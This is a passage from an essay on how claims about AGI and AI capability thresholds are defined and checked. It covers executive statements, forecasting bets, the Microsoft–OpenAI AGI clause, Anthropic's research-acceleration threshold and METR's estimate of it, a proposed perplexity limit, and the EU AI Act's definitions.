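Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less cautious than Brockman. In September he said that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He had already announced its arrival once that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In late August, less than two weeks before his September announcement, he told investors that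 the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

These statements don't fit one standard. If AGI arrived in March, Astra can't have brought it in September, and a system that is good at certain tasks is not general in the usual sense. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Huang mentioned that the training used more than 100,000 of them. He may still be right, but he had a commercial reason to say the same thing whether or not AGI had arrived, so his statement is very little evidence that it had.

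### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his social media followers, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior" (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The old name dates from 1955, when McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

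Superintelligence normally means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The order sets a much lower standard by applying the new term to everything federal law already defines as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and Deep Blue both meet it.

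The official reason for the new name is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the old one came into use. That may be true of the best systems, but the order applies the new name to the weakest as well. The order does not change which technologies the law covers, and existing statutes, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition of SI to Congress, possibly with changes to the legal definition of AI.

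Federal agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduced a project as a Super Intelligence effort and then used "AI" four times. California's governor ordered his state's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley warns of problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

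Researchers will also have to watch for false trends. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in federal documents will fall sharply in late 2026 and mentions of "super intelligence" will jump, but neither shift will be evidence of a change in the technology.

### What moving the standard costs

When people change the standard, forecasts become hard to score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Masayoshi Son both predicted AGI by 2030, but whether they were right may depend on which definition people prefer then. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance to AGI arriving by the end of 2026. If Brockman's remarks count as its arrival, the squared error is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. By the charter's definition, AGI has not arrived, and the error is 0.8², or 0.64. The same forecast is excellent or terrible depending on the definition, so the forecaster's friends and critics can each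 choose the one that suits them. Hofstadter's guess about chess was wrong, but it was more useful than a vague one because everyone could see the mistake.

Raising the standard delays warnings. Suppose an official decided in 2011 to start planning for machines that handle language well once one passed the Winograd schemas. In 2019, the official hears that the test was flawed and decides to wait for WinoGrande. GPT-4 comes close to human scores on that test four years later. The objection to the first test was fair, but the official spent those years waiting for a perfect test instead of preparing. The official could have avoided this by treating the 2019 result as a partial warning, since machines whose scores rose from 58% to 90% in three years had evidently gained some ability, even if it wasn't common sense.

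Lowering the standard produces false alarms. A school or company that reorganises itself because it believes AGI has arrived may find that it still needs the people it let go. After several false alarms, people will pay less attention to the next announcement, even though it could be true.

The federal name makes this confusion harder to avoid. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to hand society over to AI. By the order's definition, government offices have used superintelligence for decades. In December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which under the same definition would include spam filters. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that Congress would use "SI" only for a language model that was close to the high bar of superintelligence or had reached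 it. That promise requires someone to decide where the bar is.

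## Writing the standard down in advance

Nobody can tell whether Congress has kept Lieu's promise unless somebody writes the standard down before the next model comes out. The same is true of most claims that AI will soon reach human level. A usable standard needs at least seven entries. The table fills them in for the claim that by the end of 2027 an AI system will be able to do the desk work of a newly hired research assistant.

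| Entry | For this claim |
|---|---|
| System tested | Any model and harness on general sale by 1 October 2027. The harness contains no advice about these tasks, and a task may cost no more than an assistant's pay for it. |
| Task sample | 100 tasks, drawn at random from everything that assistants at ten organisations did in early 2027, including work that AI already does |
| Human comparison | Assistants hired within the past year do the same tasks, with the same files and the same right to ask questions |
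| Pass mark | Judges accept at most 10 fewer of the system's results than of the assistants' |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Three managers from other organisations, who don't know which results came from the system |
| Permitted changes | The judges may drop a task that is also unfair to people, and they publish the score with and without it |

The pass mark allows a margin because 100 tasks is a small sample. Suppose the judges accept 80% of the assistants' work. If results on different tasks are independent, an equally good system has about a 97% chance of passing, and a system whose work they accept 60% of the time has about a 7% chance. Without the margin, the equally good system would fail nearly half the time.

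The last entry lets a reader compare the new rule with the old one and apply the four questions about revised standards. It also allows for mistakes in tests. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 19 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and a rule against all changes would have left those problems as they were.

A forecaster should add a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes Anthropic for being unclear about its probability, since only some of the company's statements sound like more than 50%. It also notes that the public may have to wait to learn whether a forecast was right if companies keep their strongest systems to themselves. The example therefore requires a system on general sale, though the claim could then fail even if a company already has such a system in private.

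### Bets and forecasts

People who stake money on a claim have a reason to write it down carefully. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the winnings going to charity. Turing had left many details of the test open, so they agreed on specific rules. Three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

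The detailed rules Kurzweil had agreed with Kapor proved useful in 2014, when the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed Turing's test. It had fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil cited the rules and rejected the claim, even though he stood to gain from a pass.

The bet is still open. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes, an eighth of the length of one interview under these rules, so GPT-5's success in them doesn't settle the bet. The test's weakness is that it has only three judges, so a single result would depend a good deal on luck. If each judge had a 60% chance of taking the computer for a person, it would fool at least two of the three about 65% of the time.

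The economist Bryan Caplan chose a standard that already existed. ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams in January 2023, and he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on at least five out of six of his exams by January 2029. That March, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan lost the bet years before its deadline.

Caplan's bet had a sample of tasks and a pass mark, and it had a human comparison because he had graded his students on the same questions. He was also the judge, which would usually be a serious flaw, but he was betting against the machine, so any bias should have made him too strict. Leaked answers probably don't explain the first A, since GPT-4's training text mostly ended in 2021 and the exam was from 2022. Caplan wrote that enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Because he had used the exam to grade people, he could hardly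 have dismissed it as a poor test of economics.

Marcus made a broader bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he does. Some are fairly easy to check, while others depend on taste:

| Task, abridged | What the wording leaves open |
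|---|---|
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Which games, and how many failures "almost" allows |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | How often is "reliably" |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | How many proofs, and from which fields |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize |
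| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Who decides |

This bet is also open. Results from this autumn are relevant to several of the tasks, including Astra's play in unfamiliar games and the mathematical proofs that came with computer-checkable code. But three of the ten tasks require work of prize-winning calibre, the third being an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Brundage needs one of these three even if AI can do the other seven, so the outcome could depend on how "calibre" is interpreted.

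The forecasting site Metaculus tried to avoid matters of taste. Since 2020 it has asked when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI, meaning one system that meets four conditions:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
2. It scores at least 90% on a demanding set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande.
3. It does as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
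4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

Each condition seemed precise at the time, but the first relied on the Loebner Prize, which stopped after 2019 without anyone winning the silver medal. The third depended on developers knowing which exams were in their training data. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten, and outsiders can't check. GPT-4 did well enough on SAT mathematics in 2023 and came within 2.5 points of the mark on WinoGrande, yet the question was still unresolved in 2025. The delay was partly due to limited ability, and partly because nobody had much reason to test a system on an old video game for a forecasting site. A standard should therefore name someone who will run the test.

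### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had far more at stake in how AGI was defined. After Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, their agreements tied some of its rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined the term but didn't list the work a system had to do or set a pass mark. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That test is easier to check, but profits are weak evidence of general intelligence because a company can make that much from a very good search engine.

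In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September announcements, OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Its licence for models and products would run until 2032, even if AGI came sooner.

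OpenAI would therefore have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. A panel is a sensible way to handle that conflict of interest, but it would have had to apply the same loose definition. Each side could have argued over which jobs count, how much supervision "autonomous" allows, and whether a harness is part of the system.

The companies dropped the trigger six months later. Under the agreement of 27 April 2026, the revenue payments continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress, and the licence is no longer exclusive and runs until 2032. This explains Brockman's remark in September that the word "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract. Under the earlier terms, lawyers would have had to consider whether he meant "Welcome to the AGI era" as a serious claim.

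Fixed dates suit parties who mainly need to know when the payments stop, but they are a poor basis for a safety rule because a dangerous ability could appear before the date.

### Anthropic's rule about doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds at which the company says more precautions are needed. One is for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, the feedback that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about. The 2025 version measured progress by effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms. The threshold was two years' worth of progress in one year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that rate at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was a 35 × 35, or roughly thousandfold, increase in one year.

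The version in force since July 2026 keeps the doubling but changes what it is a doubling of. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two.
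- The baseline reflects both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The new rule fits the danger better, because a company that doubled its pace by buying twice as many chips would not have started a chain reaction. It also responds to METR (2026), which criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. But applying the new rule requires someone to judge when AI began to help significantly and what would have happened without that help. The old baseline was a calendar period, so anyone with the data could recalculate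 it.

Anthropic's public position moved quickly this year:

| 2026 | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It has missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

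The last three come from successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. The day before the final version, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

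Describing the August figure as "less than 2" was accurate, but "about 2" would have told readers more. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

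### METR's measurement

METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, trying to measure the acceleration. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

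Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

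The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. One can read that result in at least three ways:

| If the rule requires | Verdict on 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|
| A best estimate of at least 2 | Just missed |
| 95% confidence that the figure is above 2 | Clearly missed |
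| Precautions unless one can rule out 2 | Met |

The strict middle reading makes sense for a claim of success, but the bottom reading is safer for a safety threshold, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. Someone should choose between the two readings before the estimate arrives.

The choice of analysis matters as much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the estimate may fall to 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

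The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at the first Mythos model and no other change in pace. The unreleased models made that explanation hard to defend and helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had a Claude model redraw METR's chart with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted quite well. The same problem arose earlier in choosing between a bent line and two separate lines for the whole industry.

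The rest of the evidence can't settle the matter in public, because METR had to leave out most of the best of it. Anthropic explained that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes forecasts for future models, which is awkward now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on its expectations. A rule that counts expectations has an advantage, since benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the verdict.

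### What caused the acceleration

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her judgement came four days before Anthropic's own and had a different basis, since it concerned progress that had already happened.

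Cotra also explains why doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Suppose 40% of progress comes from larger training runs, which keep growing at the old rate, and 60% comes from better methods. To double the total, better methods have to arrive (2 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows only as before, labour has to increase by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. These are rough assumptions, and people tend to misjudge their own productivity. Still, a threshold of "AI doubles researchers' productivity" would probably have been met long before a threshold of doubled progress,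 and the policy explicitly distinguishes the two.

After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist gave a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread begun that year. In this explanation, the 2024 trend break was a break in OpenAI's progress that came with reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no such break then, but they sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and their progress since then looks roughly straight. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once. If both doublings had the same cause, Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning training a year later, and its speedup can be explained without supposing that AI researchers caused it.

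This is a strong objection to inferring the cause from the curve, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all companies together fits it well. The objection is compatible with Anthropic having sped up, but the July policy also depends on the cause, and a doubling due to reasoning training would not count. METR did consider causes other than AI, and thinks they probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. METR's reasons for the 80% are mostly redacted, so outsiders have to choose between a public argument and one they mostly can't read.

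The two explanations predict different trends. If Anthropic caught up once, its progress should stay roughly steady at the new rate. If AI is driving the faster progress, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, unless diminishing returns cancel the gain. Another year of scores, measured the same way, would help a good deal in distinguishing the two.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did something rare for forecasters: they wrote down numbers that let everyone see their mistake. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They published that comparison and moved their forecasts earlier. If nostalgebraist is right, they moved them too far, and readers will be able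 to see that mistake too.

### Why the baseline must stay fixed

A doubling means nothing until someone states what it is a doubling of, and keeps to it. Suppose a company's yearly progress on some index grows by half every year:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| Compared with year 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Compared with the year before | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

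The company crosses the threshold in year 3 against the fixed baseline, but it never does if the baseline moves up each year, however long the acceleration lasts. This can happen without anyone cheating, because analysts prefer recent data and last year's pace soon feels normal.

The baseline also has to suit the question. Epoch AI's figures are 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models and 14 for the best reasoning models. A company that now gains 14 points a year has more than doubled the first rate but only matched the second. Someone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up research, rather than whether reasoning training worked, should use the second. nostalgebraist's objection applies to the choice of baseline too. If the fastest progress without AI's help may come from another company, OpenAI's pace after 2024 could be the right comparison for Anthropic.

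Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose putting such choices into a procedure that all companies share. For automated research, the procedure is to measure AI progress, determine the baseline trend, and then test whether a new model breaks it. They argue that companies' own thresholds differ so much, and rely so often on private tests, that outsiders can't verify or compare them. The shared thresholds would be a minimum, so any company could set stricter ones. They set no number for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin to support one, and they said which evidence was missing.

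A safety threshold needs an eighth entry, stating what happens when someone crosses it. Anthropic's plans include recording critical development work and using AI to look for insider threats, whether from humans or AI. Its policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. A company that works out the implications only after meeting a threshold loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

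### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. TNW reported that their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

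perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on improvement would be a value that perplexity could not fall below.

This is attractive as a written standard because it is a single number, needs no panel, and changes smoothly, so there are no all-or-nothing jumps to argue about. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes models capable. For example, changing Astra's harness greatly raised its ARC-AGI-3 score without altering how well the model itself predicts text.

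Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could train a model to predict the test passages slightly worse while leaving its other abilities alone. His remaining objection is that if companies aren't allowed to improve prediction, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can raise ability a great deal without lowering perplexity, which is what the limit measures. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the idea, so the two companies may yet agree on something better. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of the whole system would be harder to evade, but it would bring back the arguments about tasks and pass marks.

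### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach, with a definition that hardly depends on ability. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The important word is "infers", which, according to European Commission guidelines from February 2025, covers machine learning and some systems that reason from encoded knowledge, but excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote.

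The Commission lists a chess program that searches through moves and uses a hand-made evaluation function as an example of a system outside the European definition of AI. Shannon proposed this design and Deep Blue used it to beat Kasparov, so Deep Blue would probably not have counted as AI under that definition. AlphaZero would count because it learned its evaluation from its own games, and so would a mediocre spam filter that learned from examples. All three qualify under the broader American definition in Trump's order.

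The Act defines AI by technique to establish which products the rules cover, not to test intelligence, for which the definition would be absurd. The definition can be applied before anyone runs a benchmark. It is also immune to the AI effect, since a program remains covered after people get used to it.

The Act is similarly indirect about the most powerful models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can calculate that number before training starts, and the harness doesn't affect it. But better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount halves every year, a model trained in 2026 with a quarter of the threshold computation can match a 2024 model trained at the threshold, and the presumption won't apply to it. The Commission can change the threshold,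 so anyone using it to compare years will have to record which value was in force.
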